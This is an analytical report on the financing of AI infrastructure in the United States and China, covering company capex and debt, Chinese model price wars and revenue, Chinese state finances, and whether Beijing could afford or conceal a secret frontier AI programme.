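A few companies do most of the American spending. In the quarter that ended in June 2026, Alphabet alone reported capex of $44.9 billion, more than four times Alibaba's $10 billion, according to Caixin Global. Direct federal spending is small by comparison. Lee cites Brookings Institution data showing about $7.2 billion of funding for federal AI contracts up to March 2026.

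The big American companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits, but those profits no longer cover the cost. At Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capex) fell from a total of $191 billion in the whole of 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium. Their net borrowing rose from $90 billion to $163 billion over the same periods, mainly through long-term bonds. Chinese companies' cash flow has also weakened, but they rely more on bank loans and share sales.

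On 1 December Moody's raised its forecast for spending by the six American companies in 2026 to $800 billion. They had generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the year to June, according to the Thai news site RYT9. Savings, borrowing and share sales have to cover the shortfall of around $150 billion.

Much of what the companies owe doesn't count as ordinary debt. In July they had about $460 billion of direct debt and $1.2 trillion of lease commitments, mostly for data centres not yet in use. These figures come from *Moodys says unprecedented AI spending threatens credit quality*, Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC report. A company that leases a data centre may never record the building as capex, so the American capex totals have the same weakness as ByteDance's.

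Venture capital pays for much of what the American laboratories do. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI took two-thirds of the world's AI venture funding in the first quarter of 2026. The laboratories spend heavily on computing from the big cloud companies, some of which also invest in them. Adding the laboratories' fundraising to the cloud companies' capex would therefore count money twice in the United States too. Moody's warns that these circular deals leave many companies dependent on the same few customers.

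The strain shows most at the weaker companies. In July Moody's rated Oracle two notches above junk, with a negative outlook, and CoreWeave was already rated junk. A large volume of loans in the wider private-credit market falls due between 2027 and 2029 and will test weaker borrowers, according to Reuters' *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says*. The strongest companies have enough cash to keep spending heavily for another year or two without much damage to their credit.

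If lenders pulled back, American spending would fall, and the ratio of American to Chinese spending would fall with it even if China spent no more than it does now. Moody's currently expects American spending to rise instead. It forecasts about $1 trillion of American capex in 2027 and $165 billion of Chinese capex, which would keep the ratio near 6 to 1.

### What a dollar buys in each country

Moody's finds that data-centre buildings and cooling systems cost much less per megawatt in China than in the United States, and that Chinese local governments help with land, subsidies and tax breaks. Construction in China is also fast, with builders routinely delivering a 100-megawatt facility in under 12 months, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

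Stan reports that The New York Times found sellers on a Chinese second-hand marketplace asking nearly $3 million for a DGX B300, a server with advanced Nvidia chips. That is about eight times the American price, and probably few large companies pay it. Some rent Nvidia chips abroad or buy the older models that the US government allows. ByteDance borrowed $29.6 billion in September for projects outside China, according to PYMNTS's *ByteDance Lands $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Advances* (2026).

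Chinese chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so matching Nvidia's computing power takes more chips and tends to take more electricity. In a leaked transcript of a call with investors, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said his company would need four of Huawei's 950 chips to match one Nvidia GB300. That doesn't necessarily make Huawei's chips more expensive, because four chips at a quarter of the price would cost the same. One large Huawei system uses about 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 system and delivers nearly twice the computing, according to an estimate in VnEconomy's *Chìa khoá giúp Trung Quốc tối ưu “từng đồng vốn” AI*. It therefore uses more than twice the electricity for the same work, though China's cheap power offsets some of the added cost.

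Suppose, as an invented example, that chips and servers make up 60% of the cost of an American AI data centre and the building makes up the other 40%. If China can put up the building for half the price, it saves 20% of the total. Paying a third more for the same computing power would cancel that saving, since a third of 60% is also 20%. If China had to pay twice as much, its data centre would cost 40% more than the American one, even with the cheaper building.

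The gap between the two countries looks much smaller when measured by electricity supply. The International Energy Agency put data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 at 52 gigawatts in the United States and 28 in China. It expects those figures to reach 100 and 67 gigawatts by 2030. Someone who suspects hidden spending could reasonably ask how China got more than half of America's capacity for about a sixth of the money.

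Part of the answer is that capacity builds up over many years, while the spending ratio covers only one. But the Chinese companies that feature in most comparisons spent even less relative to American companies in the past. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon outspent seven Chinese internet companies by about 8.5 to 1 over five years, according to figures in ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*. Those seven don't include ByteDance or the state telecoms operators. The operators held most of China's data-centre market in the 2010s and still own a third of its capacity, though much of that capacity predates the AI boom and serves ordinary websites and businesses.

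A gigawatt of power also supports less AI computing in China, because the chips are less efficient and many sit idle. World Journal's *中國大力發展AI 前人行行長：要對投資失敗做好預案* puts the average utilisation rate of processors in China's AI data centres below 30%.

The capacity figures are therefore not evidence of hidden AI computing, but they are too rough to rule it out and could easily miss a single secret site. Everlyn and colleagues count just over 24 gigawatts in China, about 4 gigawatts less than the International Energy Agency does, a difference equal to forty 100-megawatt facilities. They also note that published estimates of Chinese capacity vary by a factor of 15.

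A programme on the scale of a leading American company would be much harder to hide in the spending figures. Meta alone plans capex of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026. A secret Chinese programme matching that would cost about as much as all of the country's visible AI capex, and more if the state had to pay extra for its chips.

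## How price wars and weak revenue limit Chinese companies

Chinese companies spend less on AI than American ones partly because they earn much less from it. Seven leading Chinese developers together take in about $10.7 billion a year from their AI models, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. One reason is involution (*neijuan* in Chinese), competition so fierce that firms cut prices until almost none make a profit.

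### How involution works

Involution usually starts with subsidies. When Beijing names an industry as a priority, cities and provinces compete to attract it with cheap land, loans and money from guidance funds. Stanford SCCEI finds that government funds invest even in poorer regions, while private venture capital is concentrated on the richer coast. Many cities end up backing their own local company, and the industry can make far more than its customers will buy.

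Prices then fall, because a company that has built a factory can't get the money back by closing it. Suppose a solar panel costs $60 in materials and labour, plus $40 for its share of the factory's cost. A company that sells the panel for $70 loses $30 on it. If it stops production, it loses the whole $40, so it keeps selling at $70 and its competitors have to match the price.

Normally the weakest companies run out of money and close, and prices recover. Chinese local governments often prevent this because they want to keep the jobs and tax revenue, and may own part of the company. In 2020, when the electric-car maker Nio was nearly out of cash, investors led by the city of Hefei put in 7 billion yuan. Nio's shares soared soon afterwards, which gave other cities a reason to do the same.

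China's car industry is an example of how price wars can hurt companies. In May 2025 BYD, the country's largest maker of electric cars, cut some of its prices by as much as 34%, and other carmakers followed. The industry's profits had already shrunk to about 4% of sales in 2024. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that 129 brands were selling electric and hybrid cars in China and that only 15 of them would be financially viable by 2030.

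Beijing has been campaigning against involution since then. In June 2025, officials summoned the carmakers and told them to restrain themselves. A law that took effect that October forbids online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost. On 16 October 2026, Xi Jinping also warned against "involution-style" competition while visiting a computing hub in Inner Mongolia, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*.

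### Price cuts for AI models

So many Chinese companies released large models in 2023 that people called it the "hundred-model war". Robin Li, the head of Baidu, argued that China needed only two or three really good models, but NBR's *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* found that new start-ups kept appearing.

The price war began in May 2024, when DeepSeek released a model at a small fraction of the usual price. Within weeks ByteDance was charging less than one yuan for a million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97%, and Baidu made two of its models free.

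Chinese models remain cheap despite some recent price rises. A typical task costs between $0.04 and $0.50 on a Chinese model, $1 to $2 on OpenAI's most expensive models and $2 to $4 on Anthropic's, according to Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026).

Open weights make the price war in AI harsher than the one in cars, because anyone with enough chips can sell access to someone else's model, as if any factory could build BYD's latest car without paying for the design. These sellers have to pay for chips and electricity, but the developer also has to recover the cost of creating the model.

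In August 2026 Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, released a model called GLM-5.3 Flash and halved its prices for two weeks, hoping customers would use the model on Zhipu's own servers. By November about 20 other providers were selling access to the same model for less than Zhipu charged, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation.

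DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng thinks a developer can avoid this by keeping its prices low enough. He explained his method to investors in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months. Liang said this meant earning about six times that cost, which fits equipment that lasts five years. Other hosts cannot make money at that price because they run DeepSeek's models less efficiently. If DeepSeek tried to earn a hundred times its costs, he said, a competitor content with 20 times would take its customers.

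Liang also said that DeepSeek could raise its prices by half, or double them, without losing much business. If he is right, its low prices are partly a choice. Zhipu has much less room to raise prices, since competitors already sell Zhipu's own models for less than it does. To earn more, Moonshot and Alibaba are asking large companies that resell their open models for a share of the revenue. Expansión reports that Moonshot has discussed this with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

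### What the models earn

The research firm Rhodium Group compared the companies by annual recurring revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Most of its figures date from the summer of 2026. The table combines the figures reported in Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) and Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, before research and most other expenses.

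| Company | Annual recurring revenue | Gross margin | Company's value as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65bn | 65% | 21 |
| OpenAI | $40bn | No figure | 34 |
| ByteDance | $4bn | No figure | No figure |
| Alibaba | $2.4bn | No figure | No figure |
| Zhipu | $1.6bn | 26% | 46 |
| Moonshot | $1bn | No figure | 50 |
| MiniMax | $0.8bn | 18% | No figure |
| DeepSeek | $0.5bn | 45% | 163 |

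The video company Kuaishou accounts for the remaining $400 million or so of the Chinese total. Some of these businesses are growing so fast that a comparison made next year could look quite different. Zhipu's annualised revenue, for example, grew about twentyfold in seven months, from $74 million in January.

Low prices explain much of the revenue gap, because people use Chinese models heavily. Exame reports that Chinese models processed 46.4% of all tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models, while American models processed 35.7%. Anthropic handled 14.8% of the tokens but received more than half of customer spending.

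Chinese developers also earn little from chatbots and text models at home. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. They would lose some of their best customers if Beijing limited foreign access to Chinese models, which regulators were considering in July.

ChinaTechNews.com compares the $10.7 billion in revenue with the $139 billion that Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend on AI infrastructure this year, and concludes that revenue covers less than 8% of the spending. That percentage is only a rough guide because the two totals cover different companies. The spending total includes Huawei and the state telecoms operators but leaves out DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are in the revenue total. Data centres also last for years, so a fair test would compare their cost with several years of revenue.

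The revenue total leaves out much of what cloud companies earn by renting computing power to other businesses. Alibaba's cloud division took in 17.9 billion yuan from AI products in the third quarter of 2026, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). That is an annual rate of almost $11 billion, about as much as all seven developers earn from their models. Some of that money comes from AI laboratories, so adding the two figures would count some of it twice.

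The same crude calculation for the United States gives 13%, based on $105 billion of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic and about $800 billion of spending. AI revenue falls far short of AI investment in both countries. Chinese companies are in a weaker position mainly because their other businesses are smaller and investors are less patient with them.

### Cash flow at the internet giants

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu pay for AI largely out of what they earn from shopping, games and advertising. Price wars have reduced some of those earnings. In 2025 the online retailer JD.com entered the food-delivery market that Meituan dominated, and Alibaba joined in with a promise of 50 billion yuan in subsidies. Soon all three companies were subsidising customers' orders.

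Competition was expensive for Alibaba. In the last quarter of 2025, its net income fell by 66% and its free cash flow fell by 71% to 11.3 billion yuan. CIW's *Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu Q4 earnings reveal what AI ambition costs* attributes the declines to rapid delivery as well as AI.

Alibaba's delivery losses have since shrunk, which was the main reason its e-commerce group's profit more than tripled to 38.9 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*. Yet The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that the company had a net cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan, up from 21.8 billion a year earlier. Alibaba attributed the increase to cloud infrastructure. The food-delivery price war explains Alibaba's cash shortage in 2025 much better than it explains the one in late 2026.

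Alibaba's AI laboratory and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan that quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion, Rao reports, after losing 13.9 billion the quarter before. Its chatbot Qwen costs more to run as people use it more. The cloud division's profit of 8.8 billion yuan didn't quite cover the quarter's losses. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects the company's cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028.

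Tencent's cash outflow was twice as large, at 69 billion yuan. It spent 81.4 billion yuan on capital investment in the third quarter, more than in the whole of 2025, and also paid for computing power in advance. It still made a net profit of 63.6 billion yuan. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* notes that Google spent a similar share of its revenue, about 40%, on AI infrastructure and had a cash outflow of $9.1 billion.

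Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined outflow of only 16 billion yuan in the first half of the year, by Rhodium's count. Alibaba and Tencent alone lost more than 100 billion yuan in the following three months. ChinaTechNews.com reports that Baidu's cash flow is also negative.

Economists and investors disagree about whether a lack of money or a lack of chips holds these companies back. Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI* argues that Chinese companies have had enough capital but too little to spend it on, because they can't buy the best chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations made much the same argument in Marketplace's *Does AI look like a bubble in China, too?* (2025). Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, thinks finance will probably matter more in the long run.

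Tencent's accounts suggest that each side is right about a different year. Its spending fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting chips. In 2026 more chips reached China, including some Nvidia ones that Washington had allowed, and Tencent's spending jumped at once, so it evidently had the money in 2025. But 69 billion yuan flowed out in one quarter, and Tencent can't spend at that rate indefinitely without borrowing or selling shares.

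Selling shares has become harder. By mid-July, Zhipu's stock had risen more than 1,100% and the company had at times been worth over $127 billion, although its 2025 revenue was $106 million. Then Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and Zhipu's shares fell 40% in two days, according to Fortune (2026). By November, Zhipu and MiniMax were trading at about a tenth of their peak prices, City News Service reports.

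The STAR 50, an index of large companies on Shanghai's technology market, fell by 43% between late July and 20 November. The index includes many chipmakers, while Zhipu and MiniMax trade in Hong Kong, so the fall reflects investors' mood more than revenue from AI models. It still matters to AI companies because they raised 282 billion yuan by selling shares in the year to 21 August, according to Bianews, and DeepSeek plans to list in Shanghai.

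### What DeepSeek can afford

In the leaked transcript, Liang also said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models available right now," according to the translation that ChinaTechNews.com quotes. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, but an institution that invested in the company told 李 and 温 that it was. Liang was asking investors for money at the time, so he had a reason to stress how much he needed.

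He gave the example of a model with 800 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. Training it would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, according to OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 chips from Nvidia's older H series. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) reports that the company had about a twentieth of the computing power of its American rivals.

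Chip prices in China limit what DeepSeek can afford. Nvidia's DGX B300 server contains eight processors of the same generation as the GB300, so 50,000 processors would fill 6,250 servers. At the American price of around $370,000 each, the servers would cost roughly $2.3 billion. At the second-hand price in China, which is about eight times as high, they would cost almost $19 billion. Nobody could buy thousands of servers second-hand, but the comparison shows that export controls can make the largest models too expensive to train, even for a company with plenty of money.

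DeepSeek has become much richer since May. Its two funding rounds have brought in more than $20 billion. It also plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Live Trading News' *China's Coordinated Push in AI, Quantum Computing and Blockchain*. That is not far short of the 200,000 in Liang's example, although DeepSeek wants these chips to run its models rather than train them. Liang's remark was probably true when he made it, but it no longer describes DeepSeek's finances.

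DeepSeek still depends on investors. Live Trading News puts its revenue at about $1 billion a year by the autumn, double Rhodium's summer figure. At that rate, $20 billion is 20 years' revenue. Asia Society finds that DeepSeek has no conventional business model and that its value rests partly on the expectation of state support. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang was more optimistic and told investors that sales to businesses could soon bring a net profit, but that most resources would go into research until AI was far more capable.

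DeepSeek is therefore an exception among the Chinese start-ups. Few of the others could raise such sums, and Liang thinks China has too many companies building large models and that some will disappear. By May 2026 only a handful of leading start-ups remained from the hundred-model war, according to a Caixin story reposted by Global Neighbours. Local governments have been less successful at keeping AI start-ups alive than at keeping carmakers alive, or less willing to try.

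### Idle data centres

Local governments have done more to keep weak data centres running. According to Trivium China's *Doing Their Own Work Well*, they have cut electricity bills by up to half at some of the largest centres, partly to offset the higher power consumption of Chinese chips.

On 25 November 2026 Study Times, a newspaper published by the Central Party School, warned that some places had rushed to secure land and buy chips without asking what customers needed. Companies backed by local governments had bought chips too weak for the newest models. It said data centres that cannot find customers may never recover their costs, which would put lasting pressure on local government finances. The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) reports that 71.4% of the country's data-centre racks were occupied at the end of June.

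The 71.4% figure is compatible with the earlier estimate that processors in China's AI data centres are busy less than 30% of the time, because a customer can rent a rack and leave its processors idle for most of the day. The 71.4% also covers ordinary data centres that host websites and business software.

Racks can sit empty during a shortage because many are in unsuitable buildings. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by The Korea Times, found that older data centres often can't house AI servers and are expensive to convert. Meanwhile, the big internet companies run their advanced chips at full capacity, according to the Study Times commentary.

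The state is probably not secretly using the idle centres. A secret customer would presumably pay its bills, and the Party's own newspaper would have no reason to complain about unused centres if the state were using them, unless its writers didn't know. The state could in principle link many of the centres together, but this would not turn weak chips into advanced ones. Ginger River Review reports that Liu Yunjie, a network scientist, described tests in which training a model across sites 2,000 km apart was 98% as efficient as training it at one site.

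### Why low prices may still help China

Solar panels are a more favourable example of a price war. Panel prices fell by about 90% in the 2010s, and Chinese factories now make more than 80% of the world's supply. Many of the manufacturers lost money or went bankrupt, but China kept the industry and buyers around the world got cheaper panels.

AI could follow the same course. China had 602 million generative AI users at the end of 2025, 142% more than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. Abroad, NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that the San Francisco start-up Lindy moved all of its work from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's because DeepSeek's were ten times cheaper. In July, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter, according to Axios'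 *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

Most of the benefits of such cheap AI go to its users. A commentary in Caixin Global (2026) argues that developers capture only a small part of the value they create, because customers can easily switch between models. Private companies therefore invest less than would be best for society, which gives a government a reason to cover some of the losses. Trivium China's *Beijing’s answer to weak demand?* finds that China's leaders already accept weak consumer spending in exchange for spreading new technology through the economy.

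This is a good argument for cheap AI as industrial policy, but a weaker one for cheap AI as a way to reach the frontier. A solar panel sold at a loss still makes electricity for 25 years, whereas an AI model lasts only months before a better one replaces it. Someone then has to pay for the next model, which usually costs more to train. Low prices also bring in more users, who take up chips the company could have used for research. Alibaba's rising bill for running Qwen is an example.

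Beijing doesn't seem willing to accept unlimited losses either. Xi and the Study Times commentary both called for less waste, although the commentary also predicted that the industry would keep growing. The state appears to want cheap, widely used AI without paying for many cities to build it.

### What weak finances imply about a hidden programme

If the state were secretly paying the leading companies to do frontier research, they would be under less pressure to raise money. Alibaba sold about $10 billion of new shares in August, in a year when its share price fell by around 40%. With a secret backer, it would have had less reason to sell at such a low price. In November Wu said the company might reduce its long-term plans for computing power, though he blamed changing rules on chips and computing around the world.

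Alibaba and Tencent also publish accounts, which foreign investors and lenders study closely. A large secret subsidy would either appear there as income or require the companies to falsify their accounts for years. A subsidy would be easier to hide at ByteDance, which is unlisted and has the highest revenue and spending of the Chinese developers. But its $29.6 billion loan in September suggests it had no secret source of money on that scale.

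A subsidy of a few hundred million dollars could go unnoticed at any of these companies. The losses of Alibaba's AI laboratory and apps fell by about 3.4 billion yuan ($500 million) from one quarter to the next, and outsiders can't account for all of the change. But a subsidy that small wouldn't explain how Chinese models keep up with American ones.

State-linked sources openly provided more than 60% of investment in AI chips and servers, according to TVN24's *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować*. But Wright told CNBC that the government would probably not want to fund frontier laboratories directly.

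Company finances are much less informative about a separate military project, which the army or a ministry would pay for from its own budget. The companies' accounts would look the same whether Beijing had withheld money from them to fund such a project or had left them to the market. Their financial troubles might even make it easier to staff a secret laboratory, since researchers whose shares in Zhipu or MiniMax have lost nine-tenths of their value have less reason to stay.

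## Whether the Chinese state could pay for a hidden programme

China's total debt is more than three times its GDP, but households, companies and local governments owe most of it. The central government would pay for a secret AI programme, and its own debt is low. Even a very large secret data centre would cost it less than half a percent of GDP a year.

### Who owes what

The International Monetary Fund's *People’s Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), a review of the Chinese economy, estimates that borrowers outside the financial sector in China owed 313% of GDP in 2025. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) also puts the total above 300%, about double the 2008 level.

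| Borrower | Debt in 2025, share of GDP | Trillion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Central government | 29% | 41 |
| Local governments, official debt | 39% | 55 |
| Local government financing vehicles | 51% | 71 |
| Guidance funds and construction funds | 7% | 10 |
| All public debt, by the IMF's broad measure | 127% | 178 |
| Households | 59% | 83 |
| Companies, domestic debt | 122% | 171 |

Companies' foreign debt makes up the remaining 5% or so. Financing vehicles are companies that local governments own and use to borrow outside the official budget, mostly to build infrastructure. The company row also includes other state-owned firms, so not all of the debt in it is private.

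Beijing rejects the IMF's broad measure of government debt, which was 117% of GDP in 2024. Beijing's own figure for that year is 68.7%. The main disagreement is over the financing vehicles. Beijing counts only debts that local governments have explicitly backed, which it put at 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023. The IMF thinks the vehicles owe more than four times as much and that many cannot repay their debts from their own income. The IMF's measure is the better guide to what the state may eventually have to pay, but the dispute hardly affects the central government's own debt.

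The United States also has heavy public debt. The IMF expects American government debt to reach 142% of GDP by 2031, and Chinese government debt, broadly measured, to reach 154% by 2030. The US government still runs a deficit of 7 to 8% of GDP, so debt on this scale doesn't by itself stop a large state from spending.

### The fall in land sales

Chinese local governments control urban land and used to earn a great deal by selling developers the right to build on it. When the property market slumped, developers bought much less. Logan Wright of Rhodium Group reports in *China’s Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026) that land sales brought in 4.15 trillion yuan in 2025, less than half the 8.7 trillion of 2021. Developers pay about a year after they buy, so weak sales in late 2025 will reduce income in 2026 as well.

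Local governments had to use part of that money to compensate farmers and prepare the land for building. The IMF estimates that land sales left them with 2.5 trillion yuan after those costs in 2020 and 1 trillion in 2025.

The slump threatens the guidance funds that cities use to invest in technology. The Economist, as quoted by urbanomics in *More on the limits to China's growth trajectory*, reports that many cities pay for such funds with tax revenue and capital from local state companies. Those cities now have less income and old debts to manage. In the first 11 months of 2025, local government spending grew 0.6%, while central government spending grew 6.2%, according to *China's Economy* (Rosen, Wright and colleagues, 2025).

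Technology funds have held up better than land sales. The money available to government-backed fund managers grew by 75% in 2025, to nearly 400 billion yuan, according to the same Economist article. Either local officials are protecting technology from the cuts or central government money is replacing local money.

The property slump therefore does the most harm to Chinese AI work that depends on hundreds of cities. A secret national project would have little reason to depend on them, and central government spending is still growing.

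### Wright's argument about financial decay

Wright argues that the Chinese state is gradually losing its ability to direct the economy through banks and budgets. He calls this decay and does not predict a sudden crisis.

*CLM Insights Interview with Logan Wright* traces the problem to 2008–2016, when Chinese banks made new loans equal to a third of world GDP. Much of this money paid for local infrastructure that doesn't earn enough to repay the loans. Admitting the losses would reduce the banks' capital and how much they could lend, so they usually prefer to give the same borrowers new loans to repay the old ones. Wright says this leaves much less credit for households, private companies and new industries.

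New lending has fallen from more than 24 trillion yuan a year in early 2023 to 15.6 trillion. In December 2025, 58% of loans had an interest rate of 3% or less, more than double the share at or below the benchmark rate in 2020 and 2021. Wright takes this as a sign that more of the lending goes to state firms, which can press banks for cheap loans. The Commission reports that 86% of listed Chinese banks earn less on their lending than the industry considers sustainable, and that independent estimates put bad loans near 10% of the total, compared with the official figure of 1.5%.

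The government's income has also shrunk. Taxes and other ordinary revenue fell from 21.7% of GDP in 2015 to 15.4% in 2025, when the deficit reached 9%. Including land sales, the government took in almost 1.1 trillion yuan less in 2025 than the year before. That drop was larger than the estimated total investment in AI and robotics hardware in China that year.

In ChinaTalk's *Logan Wright on Broken China*, Wright also says the economy probably shrank in the second and third quarters of 2026, whereas official figures show 4.3% growth in the second quarter.

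Because of these trends, he thinks a shortage of money may eventually hold back Chinese AI more than a shortage of chips. The Hoover Institution's *Broken China* (2026) summarises his argument that Beijing's support for unproductive state firms leaves it unable to fund industries that could produce growth. But in an analysis published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, David Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named chips as their main constraint.

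Wright's argument is strong for the whole economy, where falling credit affects thousands of companies at once, but it applies much less to one secret project. Even Wright, the leading advocate of the decay argument, doesn't claim that China couldn't pay for a hidden programme. His Foreign Affairs article, *China's Moment of Weakness*, predicts that China will struggle to keep modernising its military and developing new technology, but adds that "budgets can always prioritize these efforts". In the CLM interview he also accepts that Beijing can channel more money to the armed forces.

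### Why Beijing can still borrow

The central government can borrow cheaply. Its ten-year bonds paid about 1.8% in 2025, so borrowing 150 billion yuan ($22 billion) would cost 2.7 billion yuan a year in interest. The IMF expects China to keep financing its debt at favourable rates because the country saves about 42% of its GDP.

Capital controls keep most of those savings in China. *The AI boom, China's walled-in wealth and the financial barriers* (Tooze, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that yuan deposits are worth $50 trillion. It also mentions reports that between $800 billion and $1 trillion left China in 2025 despite the controls. But most savers have few alternatives to Chinese banks, and commercial banks hold over 70% of government bonds.

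Beijing can also tell banks what to finance. The central bank is helping state policy banks, which lend for government purposes, to support 500 billion yuan ($75 billion) of new investment in strategic industries between late 2025 and the end of 2026. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, describes a wider overhaul of the financial system to give technology companies more money and accept more risk. A commentary in Caixin Global recommends that the state go further and use bank credit to build AI computing centres.

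Wright could fairly reply that the banks acquired so many bad loans by lending on instruction. That problem matters less for a secret laboratory than for an industry, because the state would treat the laboratory's cost like that of a missile programme and would not expect a profit.

A government can also protect one project from cuts more easily than hundreds. China has spread its AI money widely, and Wang reports that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in the past two years. Beijing is now trying to concentrate at least some of the spending. The Commission describes reported guidance that bars local governments and state firms from building small data centres, requires approval for medium-sized ones and confines large ones to national hubs. A government can fund a big project by cancelling many small ones, even when its total income is falling.

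### What a secret site would cost

One Nvidia DGX B300 server is about as fast as 18 H100 chips, according to Nvidia's published specifications. A site of 100,000 H100e would need about 5,600 of these servers, costing $2.1 billion at the American price of $370,000 each. If the building, power supply and network cost the same again, the total would be $4.1 billion. A site of a million H100e would cost $41 billion.

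The servers sell second-hand in China for about eight times as much, and at those prices the smaller site would cost about $18.5 billion and the larger one about $185 billion.

The table spreads the cost of each site over two years, because a slower project would be out of date when it opened. It also includes staff, electricity and other running costs of $1 billion a year at the smaller site and $2 billion at the larger one, both rough assumptions. The last row shows what China would spend at 0.4% of its GDP, the share of US GDP that the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

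| Programme | Cost per year | Share of GDP | Share of central government's own spending | Compared with official defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e, American prices | $3bn | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 100,000 H100e, Chinese second-hand prices | $10bn | 0.05% | 1.5% | 4% |
| 1 million H100e, American prices | $23bn | 0.1% | 3.5% | 9% |
| 1 million H100e, Chinese second-hand prices | $95bn | 0.45% | 15% | 36% |
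| Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP | $84bn | 0.4% | 13% | 31% |

The shares are based on the IMF's estimate of China's GDP in 2025, 140.2 trillion yuan, and an exchange rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The Finance Ministry's 2025 budget gave the central government 4.35 trillion yuan for its own spending, including 1.78 trillion for defence. The budget also gave the provinces more than 10 trillion yuan in transfers, which the table leaves out.

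China could easily afford the smaller site at either price. The larger site at American prices would cost about as much as Beijing added in 2025 to its subsidies for trading in old appliances. Il Giornale's *Il miracolo economico della Cina si sta spegnendo* reports that Beijing put about $54 billion into eight large financial institutions in September 2026, which is more than the larger site would cost.

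The most expensive case, which is only a stress test, would seriously strain the central budget but would not be impossible to fund. Official defence spending is about 1.3% of GDP, and adding the whole cost would raise it to about 1.7%.

China's central and local governments together spend about a third of GDP, by the IMF's count. An AI programme costing 0.4% of GDP, the Manhattan Project's peak share, would take about 1.2% of that spending, close to the 1% of US federal spending that the Manhattan Project took in its peak year. The AI programme would take a much larger share of the central government's own spending, because most public spending in China is local.

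These results would change little if China's economy were smaller than Beijing says. *China's Moment of Weakness* suggests that the country accounts for about 15% of the world economy, while official data imply 16.7%. The lower figure would raise each share of GDP by about a ninth, so the most expensive site would cost 0.5% of GDP.

Chip prices affect the result much more than China's debts do. The gap between American and Chinese second-hand prices changes the annual cost of the larger site by more than $70 billion. Foreign currency wouldn't be an obstacle, since China has official reserves of about $3.7 trillion.

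### Where the money could hide

China's official defence budget leaves out much of its military spending. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks arms and military budgets worldwide, estimated the total at $314 billion in 2024, about a third above the official figure. SIPRI starts with the official budget and adds estimates for the paramilitary police, the coast guard, payments to former soldiers, and military research and construction funded from other budgets.

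The US Defense Department's December 2024 report on the Chinese military put spending in the same year higher, at $330 billion to $450 billion, which is 40 to 90% above the official budget. The department names some of the items that budget leaves out, such as research and foreign weapons, but does not publish a full calculation.

Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated China's military spending in 2022 at $711 billion. She added items missing from the official budget, but much of her total comes from adjusting for lower wages and prices in China. The total is an estimate of what American forces would have to pay for the same people and equipment, so it doesn't mean that Beijing has hundreds of billions of dollars extra to spend on chips.

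SIPRI's figure is about $80 billion higher than the official budget. SIPRI works largely from published Chinese documents, so most of that difference has a known use and is not a secret fund. To pay for a hidden AI programme, Beijing would have to disguise it as one of the known items or keep its budget out of the documents altogether.

China could hide a programme costing $3 billion or $10 billion a year within military research without noticeably changing any outside estimate. A $23 billion programme would be harder to hide, but the estimates are too far apart to rule it out. A $95 billion programme would cost more than the entire amount SIPRI adds to China's official military budget. Beijing would have to leave most of that money out of its published accounts or take it from other military work, and people in the army and ministries who lost funding would probably notice.

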